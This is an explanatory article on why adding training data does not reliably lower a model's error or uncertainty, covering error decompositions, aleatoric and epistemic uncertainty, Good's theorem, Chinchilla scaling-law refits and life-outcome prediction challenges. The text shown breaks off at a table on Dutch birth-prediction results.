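# Why more training data does not reliably reduce a model's uncertainty or error

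## Prediction error, uncertainty, and what "more data" can mean

In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about an outcome, often as probabilities. A learning algorithm builds this function from training data, which consists of past cases with recorded outcomes. When predictions are wrong or vague, the standard advice is to collect more training data. This is often good advice, because the problem is often too few examples. But predictions also go wrong because the outcome depends on things nobody recorded, the chosen kind of model cannot express the real pattern, or the examples came from the wrong population. More examples of the same kind do little to fix these problems.

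Suppose a school authority wants to predict pupils' exam grades at sixteen from a questionnaire they filled in at twelve, a task much like one that researchers have attempted with real families. The authority has the grades of 2,000 pupils in one city and their answers to forty questions. The model does badly, and someone proposes to get more data. That could mean at least four things:

- surveying more pupils in the same city, which adds rows to the table;
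- asking each pupil more questions, which adds columns;
- obtaining cleaner answers, for instance by taking attendance from the school register instead of from the pupils' memory;
- surveying pupils in towns and villages that the sample has so far missed.

These cost different amounts and fix different problems. If sleep matters a great deal for grades and no question covers sleep, adding another 10,000 pupils will not make up for the missing information. The *acquisition class* is the set of ways of collecting further data that someone is actually considering, and leaving it unstated causes a good deal of confusion. From here on, "more data" without qualification means more rows from the same source.

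### Being wrong and being unsure

*Prediction error* is how far a model's predictions are from the outcomes, averaged over the cases on which the model will be used. *Predictive uncertainty* is how spread out the model's own probabilities are. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) relates both to a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. Uncertainty is the penalty we would expect if the model's probabilities were correct, and error is the penalty that real outcomes produce.

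A common measure of prediction error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The matching measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, and both are measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A model that gives a pupil a 99% chance of passing has an uncertainty of 0.08 bits, but if the pupil fails, its loss is 6.6 bits. A model that gave a 50% chance would have had an uncertainty and a loss of 1 bit each.

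Uncertainty and error can also move separately when averaged over many pupils. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give the example of an outcome whose true probability is 0.7. A model that answers 0.7 and a model that answers 0.3 have the same entropy, 0.88 bits, but their average log losses are 0.88 and 1.37 bits. Correcting the second model's answer to 0.7 therefore cuts its error by more than a third and leaves its uncertainty unchanged. Changing the first model's answer from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers its uncertainty to 0.29 bits but raises its error to 1.35 bits.

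More data can even raise a model's uncertainty to a more accurate level. Alamri and colleagues trained neural networks on a simulated two-class problem with known probabilities. With few examples, the networks' predictions were overconfident and far from the true probabilities. As the sample grew, the predictions moved closer to those probabilities, and the uncertainty rose until it matched the real unpredictability of the outcome. The change in the networks' confidence would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the extra data helped.

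### Four parts of the error

To say what more pupils would do for the authority's model, one has to break its error into parts. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, supplied the version that learning theorists now use. Write $R(f)$ for the prediction error of a function $f$, and distinguish four functions:

- $f^*$, the best possible predictor that uses the given input variables;
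- $f_F$, the best function in the chosen class $F$, say all formulas that add up a fixed number of points per answer;
- $f_n$, the function in $F$ that best fits the $n$ training examples;
- $\hat f$, the function that training actually delivered.

Then

$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

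The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds by construction. Bottou and Bousquet state it for the excess over $R(f^*)$ and average it over the random choice of training set.

*Irreducible error*, or the noise floor, is the error that remains even with the best possible predictor. If two pupils give the same answers to forty questions, but one gets top marks and the other fails, any function of the answers must still predict the same grade for both. With numerical grades and squared error, the floor equals the variance of grades among pupils with identical answers, averaged over all pupils. This error is irreducible only for those forty questions, and adding another question can lower it.

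*Approximation error* is how much more error the best model in the class has than the best possible predictor. If missed lessons hurt only pupils who have no help at home, a formula that adds fixed points for each answer cannot represent this, because the effect of one answer depends on another. Even the best such formula fitted to data on every pupil in the country would have this fault.

*Estimation error* comes from fitting to a sample of 2,000 pupils instead of the whole population. The sample has quirks (perhaps the left-handed pupils in it happened to do well), and the fitted function reproduces them.

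*Optimisation error* is the extra error that results when training does not find the best fit to the sample. It may be deliberate. Bottou and Bousquet consider algorithms that stop once the fit is within a set tolerance of the best, since the sample is itself inexact and fitting it exactly gains little. Alamri and colleagues note that this term can be negative, because a function that fits the sample slightly less well sometimes predicts new cases better.

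*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that this decomposition is similar to the bias–variance decomposition but not identical. Bias concerns the average of the functions a model would learn from many training sets, whereas approximation error concerns the best function in the class, whether or not any training set would lead to it.

The resources that act on the four terms differ:

| Change | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation |
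|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pupils from the same source | same | same | usually falls | either way |
| A larger class that contains the old one | same | falls or stays | usually rises | may rise |
| More computation | same | same | same | usually falls |
| New questions | falls or stays | either way | usually rises | either way |

A second experiment by Alamri and colleagues, which varied the width of a neural network on the same simulated problem, shows that one of these terms can shrink as another grows. With 20,000 examples, widening the network brought the predictions close to the truth, because the narrowest networks could not represent it. With 200 examples, an intermediate width did best. Wider networks could almost memorise the examples and became overconfident.

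Limited computing time can also make extra examples useless. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem *small-scale* if the number of available examples is the limit and *large-scale* if computing time is. In a large-scale problem, the learner already has more examples than it can process in the time allowed, so adding more changes nothing without faster hardware or a more efficient algorithm.

Cleaner answers can belong in more than one place in the table, depending on what is cleaned. If the authority replaces remembered attendance with the register, both in the training data and for the pupils whose grades it later wants to predict, it has in effect given the model a better input variable, and the noise floor can fall. If it only corrects clerical mistakes in the training grades, the fitted function picks up less noise and estimation error shrinks, provided the mistakes were random.

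The usual analysis of estimation error assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the population the model will be used on. That assumption fails if the authority trains the model on city pupils and applies it to villages. Adding more city pupils will bring the model closer to the best formula for the city, but that formula may be wrong for the villages, and in that case more city data will not close the remaining gap.

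### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can also be decomposed, though its decomposition is older and looser than the one for error. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is ascribed to chance in the outcome and would remain even if one fully knew the process. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ascribed to lack of knowledge of the process. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions, whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Somebody who knows no Swahili may give 50% to each answer to both questions, but a dictionary would settle only the one about the word.

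*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", the description many readers remember from this literature. Kendall and Gal held that in computer vision, where images are plentiful, data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty but not the noise, so one should model the noise. Their description makes "epistemic" and "removable by data" sound like one idea, but whether they are is disputed.

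Kendall and Gal used Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting. They estimated the epistemic part of the uncertainty by sampling several settings and measuring the spread among their predictions. More examples typically narrow the distribution over weights and shrink the spread, but both cover only one class of networks.

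Hüllermeier and Waegeman are explicit about what that leaves out. Under "epistemic" they put both the gap between the learned function and the best one in its class, and the gap between the best one in the class and the best possible predictor. Enough examples let a consistent learner close the gap inside the class. The other gap vanishes only on the assumption that the class contains the truth. (They call the gap inside the class "approximation uncertainty", which is unfortunate, since it corresponds to estimation error.)

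The usual formula for the split applies to a model with uncertain parameters $\theta$, such as network weights. Write $H$ for entropy, $D$ for the training data, $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\, H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

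The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the entropy the outcome would have if $\theta$ were known, averaged over the values of $\theta$ that remain plausible given the data. The remainder is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is how much one would expect to learn about $\theta$ by seeing the outcome.

A coin of unknown bias makes this concrete. Let $\theta$ be its probability of heads, and begin with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The averaged prediction is 50% heads, so the total is 1 bit. The average entropy of a coin with known $\theta$ is

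$$\int_0^1 \left[-\theta \log_2 \theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)\right] d\theta = \frac{1}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

which leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. A coin known to be fair also has a total of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this very comparison to show that the prediction alone, 50% in both cases, cannot distinguish ignorance from knowledge of a fair chance. Bayes' rule gives the figures after some tosses:

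| State of knowledge | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 tosses, 5 heads | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 100 tosses, 50 heads | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 tosses, 9 heads | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

When the tosses split evenly, the data remove nearly all the epistemic uncertainty, as Kendall and Gal say they should, but the next toss is as uncertain as it was at the start. The next toss becomes more predictable only in the lopsided run.

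The aleatoric column deserves some suspicion because it rises from 0.72 to 0.99 although the coin has not changed. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that with finite data this term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be poor. The 0.72 is an average over all the coins this one might be, and it describes the state of belief more than it describes the coin.

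The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also shifts when the inputs change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when only one feature is known but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second feature makes the class predictable where it had been a matter of chance. It also makes the model harder to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty and means the learner needs more training examples.

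### What "neither necessary nor sufficient" claims

More data would be *sufficient* for better predictions if adding examples always reduced the error and could reduce it to any desired level. It would be *necessary* if nothing else could reduce the error. Both claims are universal, so one clear counterexample refutes either.

Suppose the school authority's model has a mean squared error of 100, of which 60 is irreducible, 20 is approximation error, 15 is estimation error and 5 is optimisation error. Surveying unlimited pupils from the same city would remove the estimation error, leaving a total of 85 if training goes no better or worse than before. More data are therefore not sufficient, because although the first few thousand pupils may help a lot, no number of pupils will take the error below a certain level. More data are also not necessary, because the authority could reduce the approximation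 error by letting answers interact in the formula, or the optimisation error by training for longer, without surveying anybody. "The same data" here means the same rows and columns, so a new question counts as new data even if every pupil who answers it is already in the table.

More data is neither sufficient nor necessary to reduce a model's uncertainty. In the coin example, total uncertainty stayed at 1 bit after a hundred evenly split tosses. Anyone can also reduce a model's uncertainty without more data by sharpening its probabilities, as in the step from 0.7 to 0.95, but that kind of reduction is not an improvement.

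Whether more data is enough also depends on the acquisition class, meaning the kinds of data that can be added. An authority that can only add rows cannot get below the floor of 85. If it can add questions, it can also lower the irreducible 60, but nobody can tell from the existing table by how much.

This shows only that more data does not always help, not that data are usually useless or that a model can learn without any. If the authority had surveyed 200 pupils instead of 2,000 and fitted a flexible model to them, estimation error might well have been the largest of the four terms, and surveying more pupils the best use of its money.

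## What more data does reduce, and under which conditions

When estimation error is the largest part of a model's error, more examples are an effective cure, and theory gives a fair idea of how fast they work. The simplest model the school authority could build ignores the questionnaire and predicts the city's average grade for every pupil. The authority does not know that average, so it substitutes the average of a random sample. If grades have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 points, the average of $n$ pupils typically misses the true one by the *standard error*,

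$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 1.5 points for 100 pupils, 0.75 for 400 and 0.15 for 10,000. The square root appears because chance deviations partly cancel. The sum of $n$ independent grades has a variance of $n\sigma^2$, so their average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Ten times the precision therefore costs a hundred times as many pupils.

Predictions for individual pupils improve much less. The mean squared error for a new pupil is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$, or $225 + 225/n$, which is 270 with 5 pupils in the sample, 227.25 with 100 and 225.02 with 10,000. The 225 is the variance of the grades, the noise floor for a model that uses no inputs. Estimation error adds only 2.25 with 100 pupils, so sampling another 9,900 barely reduces the total.

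A model that has more to learn needs more pupils. Suppose the class $F$ contains $M$ candidate formulas for predicting whether a pupil will pass, and the loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. For one formula fixed in advance, the error on the sample is just another average, so it lies close to the true error when $n$ is large. But the learner picks its formula after seeing the sample, and with many candidates one of them may look good by luck. To rule this out, all $M$ sample errors have to be close to the true errors at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that any one of them is far off. Adding up the $M$ chances shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every sample error is within

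$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true error. The best-fitting formula $f_n$ does at least as well on the sample as the truly best formula $f_F$, and the sample can mislead by at most $\varepsilon$ about each, so

$$R(f_n) - R(f_F) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

With a million formulas, 2,000 pupils and $\delta = 0.05$, the estimation error is at most 13 percentage points. With 200,000 pupils it is at most 1.3 points. Using a trillion formulas instead of a million would raise the 13-point bound only to 18, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $M$. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is often far smaller. Realistic classes contain infinitely many functions, so theorists replace $\ln M$ with another measure of the class's richness, but the bound still depends on richness divided by sample size, usually under a square root. In favourable cases there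 is no square root, as in the $225/n$ above.

### Good's theorem

Decision theory has a more general argument for data. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use all the available evidence, when the probability of a win is correct relative to whatever evidence the bettor uses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the answer that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage. Good considered an agent who assigns each hypothesis a probability and each outcome a utility (a number for how good it is), then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. He proved that such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

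Suppose the authority must decide whether to pay £400 for a pupil's tutoring. Tutoring is worth £1,000 if the pupil is at risk of failing and nothing otherwise, and the authority puts the risk at 30%. The expected value of tutoring is £300 − £400 = −£100, so the authority would do nothing. Now suppose it can use a free test that flags 80% of the pupils at risk and 20% of the others. The chance of a flag is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and by Bayes' rule a flagged pupil is at risk with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. Tutoring a flagged pupil is therefore worth £232 on average. The risk for an unflagged pupil is about 10%, so the authority would still do nothing. Before the result is known, the expected value of testing and then deciding is 0.38 × £232 = £88, compared with £0 for deciding now.

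The general proof takes a few lines. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, let $E_k$ be the possible results of the observation, and define

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is $E_k$. An agent who chooses now must pick one act for all results. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, and Bayes' rule guarantees that the best act after seeing $E_k$ is the one with the largest $f(j,k)$. The theorem is then the inequality

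$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

Looking at free evidence before acting never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. Expected utility stays the same only when the same act is best whatever the result.

The theorem also covers uncertainty. If the acts are probability forecasts and the utility is minus the log loss, the best expected utility is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Free evidence therefore never raises expected entropy, although a single result can raise the actual entropy. In the tutoring example, the authority starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the pupil is at risk. A flag raises this to 0.95 bits, since 63% is closer to an even chance than 30% is, and no flag lowers it to 0.46 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.65 bits.

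The main limitation of Good's theorem as an argument for collecting data is that it concerns only the gain an agent expects under its own beliefs, so it holds even when those beliefs are wrong. The £88 is what the authority expects to gain if the test works as it thinks. If the test is worthless in the villages and flags half of all pupils there at random, the authority will tutor those pupils and lose £50 per pupil tested, while still believing that it gains £88.

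Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes the remaining assumptions explicit. The observation must be cost-free, and the agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Observing must also not change the situation, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The theorem also depends on the decision theory. Under Richard Jeffrey's theory, which counts an act partly as a sign of how things already stand, it can be better to refuse a cost-free observation. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions to find out why.

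The theorem assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' rule. Most machine learning training procedures do not do this, even approximately, so the theorem does not apply to them, and some learners do get worse with more examples.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known measurement of what data buys comes from language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 of them, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted the formula

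$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The loss is log loss per token, with natural logarithms. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the three terms from a decomposition much like the one in the previous section. $E$ is the irreducible error. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the approximation error, which comes from using a network with only $N$ parameters, even if it were perfectly trained. $B/D^{\beta}$ combines estimation and optimisation error, because a network that sees each token once has both a finite sample and a finite number of training steps. The exponents determine how quickly the last two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. With the published $\beta$ of 0.28, doubling the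 tokens multiplies the last term by $2^{-\beta}$, a cut of 18%. In theory, the exponent for this kind of training can be as high as 0.5, so the term shrank more slowly with data for these models than the square-root rule would suggest.

Those constants did not last. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from the colours and positions of dots in one of the 2022 figures, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. They also found less heavily rounded versions of the 2022 constants in comments in the paper's source file. All three sets are shown here, followed by the losses they imply for a model of Chinchilla's size:

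| | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$, $\alpha$ | 406.4, 0.34 | 406.4, 0.3392 | 482.01, 0.3478 |
| $B$, $\beta$ | 410.7, 0.28 | 410.7, 0.2849 | 2085.43, 0.3658 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| **Loss, 1.4 trillion tokens** | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
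| Data term, 2.8 trillion tokens | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| **Loss, 2.8 trillion tokens** | 1.908 | 1.895 | 1.957 |
| **Loss, unlimited tokens** | 1.773 | 1.779 | 1.899 |

For a model with 70 billion parameters, doubling the training data lowers the loss by 1.5% with the printed constants, 1.3% with the unrounded ones and 0.9% with the re-fit. Unlimited data would lower it by 8%, 7% and 4%, respectively. The reduction is limited because, in the formula, adding data doesn't change $E$ or the size term.

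How much more data helps, compared with more parameters, depends on which constants are used. With the unrounded 2022 constants, doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.025 and doubling the parameters lowers it by 0.018. With the re-fit, either doubling lowers it by about 0.017. Besiroglu and colleagues show the same difference in the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which is about 70 under the 2022 constants and about 20 under theirs. Chinchilla was trained at a ratio of 20, in line with the two other methods in the 2022 paper.

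Rounding caused some of the problem. Shortening the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens. The larger fault was in the fitting. The 2022 team's optimiser averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before finding the best fit.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which governs how fast the best model size grows with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider from 240 training runs. By the square-root rule, shrinking it to the reported width would take $50^2 = 2{,}500$ times as many runs, or 600,000, but Hoffmann and colleagues had a few hundred.

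Later work has confirmed the correction and made the constants look even less certain. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another re-fit, using 115 points from the published figure. It put $a$ near 0.50, in line with the original advice to grow models and data together, but with an interval more than forty times wider than the one reported in 2022. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports fits to 217 of the Chinchilla points, and the constants changed depending on whether the fit minimised misfit in the loss or in its logarithm.

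Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked how many different curves fit such data about equally well. On four sets of real training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, they searched for alternatives that fitted at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Part of that range arose because the standard procedure optimised poorly. But two fits to simulated data still differed 75-fold, even though both were provably within 1% of the best possible fit.

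The constants in the table are therefore best read as describing one family of models, trained on one collection of text by 2022. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the constants also assume that every token is new, and repeated text needs a different formula. The qualitative pattern has held up. As data increases, the data term shrinks ever more slowly towards zero, and the other terms do not change.

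### What the fitted floor measures

Hoffmann and colleagues write that $E$ "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. There are good reasons to doubt that a few hundred training runs measured this.

$E$ is the value the curve approaches as $N$ and $D$ both go to infinity. It can only be extrapolated, and no model in the fit had more than about 16 billion parameters. The extrapolation assumes that both excess terms keep following power laws. A slightly different curve can fit the same runs about as well, for example one with a higher floor and a steeper approach to it. The 2024 re-fit changed the 2022 constants in this way, raising $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, though both values estimate the same entropy of text.

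$E$ also absorbs any error that is the same in every run. If a flaw in the training recipe adds 0.1 to every model's loss per token, regardless of size and data, the fit includes that 0.1 in the constant. Limited context has a similar effect. In Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation, the perfect predictor sees only a fixed maximum number of preceding tokens, so a model that reads further back could in principle achieve a loss below $E$. The value of $E$ also depends on the collection of text and how the tokenizer splits it. $E$ is a useful estimate of the loss that will remain after adding more parameters and more tokens of the same kind, but other changes might still reduce it.

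### An experiment on epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The Chinchilla runs measured error, whereas Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, examined whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more examples while aleatoric uncertainty stays the same. They used language models that another team had trained to classify texts in six datasets, both on each full training set and on a tenth of it. The full sets included 20,000 film reviews and 448,000 encyclopedia entries.

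Heiss and colleagues grouped these models into ensembles, which are sets of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. They split the uncertainty using the entropy formula from the coin example, with the ensemble's members replacing the plausible parameter values, so the epistemic part reflects how much the members disagree. The members of a raw ensemble may disagree too much or too little, so before measuring, Heiss and colleagues adjusted each ensemble with two constants. One sharpens or softens every member's probabilities, and the other widens or narrows the disagreement. They chose the pair that gave the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

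With the full training set, estimated epistemic uncertainty was lower on all six datasets for ensembles of 50 and on five of the six for ensembles of 5. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose on some datasets and fell on others, with a slight increase on average. Heiss and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the fact that a model trained on too few examples also estimates the noise in the outcome poorly. The coin of unknown bias showed the same effect.

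This is decent evidence that the two quantities respond differently to more rows, as the theory predicts, but it is not strong evidence for more than that. Each dataset had only two training-set sizes, and the ensembles for the two sizes drew on different pools of candidate models. The reduced version also kept all the held-out examples, so the film-review ensembles "trained on 2,000 examples" used another 5,000 for selection and adjustment. Heiss and colleagues suggest that one could have guessed from the small training sets alone which tasks would gain from more examples, namely those with a large epistemic share, such as film reviews and tweets. They add that the estimates are noisy and hard to compare across datasets, and that their experiments are too limited to settle the matter.

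If the models in an ensemble are too simple for the task, they will tend to agree on the same wrong answer, and a measure based on their disagreement will count their shared approximation error as aleatoric uncertainty. This problem vanishes when the models are flexible enough, but anyone using the measure still has to know whether they are.

### The conditions

More rows can be relied on to bring predictions as close as one likes to the best possible predictor, leaving only the noise floor, when four conditions hold:

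- *The examples come from where the model will be used.* The error bound compares the sample with the population that produced it, so it promises nothing about the villages if every pupil in the sample lives in the city.
- *The model class contains the truth.* Otherwise the model is *misspecified*, and more data leave its approximation error in place, such as the size term of about 0.08 at a fixed 70 billion parameters. A class that grows along with the data can also satisfy the condition in the long run.
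- *The target is identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data from the source would determine it. Average grades among pupils like those surveyed are identifiable. The effect of a tutoring scheme that no surveyed pupil has attended is generally not, unless the authority adds assumptions from elsewhere.
- *The learner uses the data well.* It must come close to the best fit and must not chase accidents of the sample. The 2022 Chinchilla fit failed on the first count. Its optimiser stopped so early that the estimates barely moved when the team resampled the runs, and with the same fault in place, thousands more runs would not have put them right.

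## Noise and unmeasured causes

Even when all four conditions hold, more rows bring a model only as far as the noise floor. Under squared error, that floor is the average variance in grades among pupils who gave identical answers. For inputs $X$, outcome $Y$ and any prediction function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-g(X))^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\right]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-g(X))^2\right]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

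The name "learning error" comes from Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. It covers approximation, estimation and optimisation error together. The irreducible term contains neither $g$ nor the number of training examples, so neither a better algorithm nor more rows can change it. But it does contain $X$. If someone records a further variable $Z$, the old floor splits in two:

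$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z]\mid X)\right].$$

The first part is the new floor, and the second is how far the floor drops. The drop is large if $Z$ separates cases that used to look identical into groups with different average outcomes. It is never negative, so adding a variable cannot raise the floor.

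### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose two fair coin tosses set two switches, each up or down, and the task is to predict whether a lamp is lit. If the switches are wired in series, the lamp lights only when both are up. If they are wired like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, it lights when exactly one is up. The floor, in bits of log loss, depends on which switches someone has recorded:

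| Recorded | Series lamp | Staircase lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Neither switch | 0.81 | 1 |
| One switch | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both switches | 0 | 0 |

Suppose only one of the series lamp's two switches is recorded, and the lamp lights only when both are up. Half the time the recorded switch is down and the lamp is certainly dark. The other half it is up and the lamp has an even chance of being lit, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. A million more observations of this switch and the lamp would make the estimate of that chance very precise, but the average uncertainty would stay at 0.5 bits. Recording the other switch as well removes this uncertainty completely, and a few dozen observations are then plenty to learn the rule.

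A staircase lamp controlled by two switches is a harder case. Recording one switch does not help predict whether the lamp is on, although the two switches together determine it. Anyone who tested each variable separately would discard both.

If the unrecorded switch in the series circuit were replaced with a fundamentally random device, the recorded data would look exactly the same. An analyst therefore could not determine from any number of rows whether the remaining half bit of uncertainty comes from pure chance or from a missing column.

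### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, was a real counterpart to the school authority's problem. It used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, with extra recruitment of unmarried mothers. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen from survey data collected between birth and age nine. For school grades, they had 12,942 variables and 2,121 training cases. The organisers scored the entries on other families by $R^2$, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best score for grades was 0.19. Across the six outcomes, the best entries did only modestly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert, as Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey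 Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*.

A score of 0.19 could mean that the error floor is high, that 2,121 cases are too few to learn from 12,942 variables, or both. To find out more, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They picked many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's predictions. The lead interviewer did not know the children's predicted or actual grades.

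The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error. One is causes that arise after the last survey used for the prediction. A boy the study calls Charles attended an online school and mostly did well, working upstairs where his parents could watch him. In the one term for which the study recorded grades, he had moved to the basement and was playing video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the predicted average was 3.15. Another source is causes that already existed by age nine but that the surveys did not cover. Lola did much better than predicted, and had a neighbour, grandparents and an aunt who made up for a chaotic home.

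The remaining source of error is coarse measurement. At nine, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her answer gave a model no way to distinguish her from other children who chose it. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, but her actual average was 1.25.

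The interviews did not suggest a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Important causes were often specific to one child, like the landlord who built a home gym for a tenant's son. The interviews are good evidence that such causes exist, but not of how much of the error they account for, because most people asked about a bad school year can name something that went wrong, and children with the same misfortune may well have got ordinary grades.

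### Does a low score reveal the floor?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible. They attribute the gap between prediction and outcome to imperfect inputs, an imperfectly measured outcome, a wrong function and pure chance. Researchers can work on the first three, but nobody can tell when only chance is left. Claims about predictability are therefore "entirely conditional on information sets", and an outcome that is hard to predict today might become easy.

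Lundberg and colleagues agree with much of this. They also define irreducible error relative to a task, and say that changing the task can reduce it. The important disagreement is over what a disappointing score proves, and Yan and Rahal are right about that. The error a model has achieved sets an upper limit on the irreducible error, but no lower limit. An $R^2$ of 0.19 therefore implies that the irreducible error for those variables is at most about 81% of the variance in grades, and it could be far lower.

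Their point about measuring the outcome also has some support. Charles's grades in a single term were a poor guide to how he did at school, and an average over several years would have been a fairer target. Cantrell and colleagues found that outcomes combining several survey answers had a median $R^2$ of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest, which is consistent with chance variation in single answers partly canceling out.

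But an argument that the error floor might be low is not evidence that it is. Yan and Rahal also make the checkable suggestion that administrative records and newer computational methods "begin to allow high accuracy".

### Registers and language models

The best check so far is PreFer, a Dutch competition that Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. Entrants predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, some using a survey and others using government registers covering the whole population. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) and recall (the share of people who had a child that the model correctly identified).

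| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 987 | about 4 million |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
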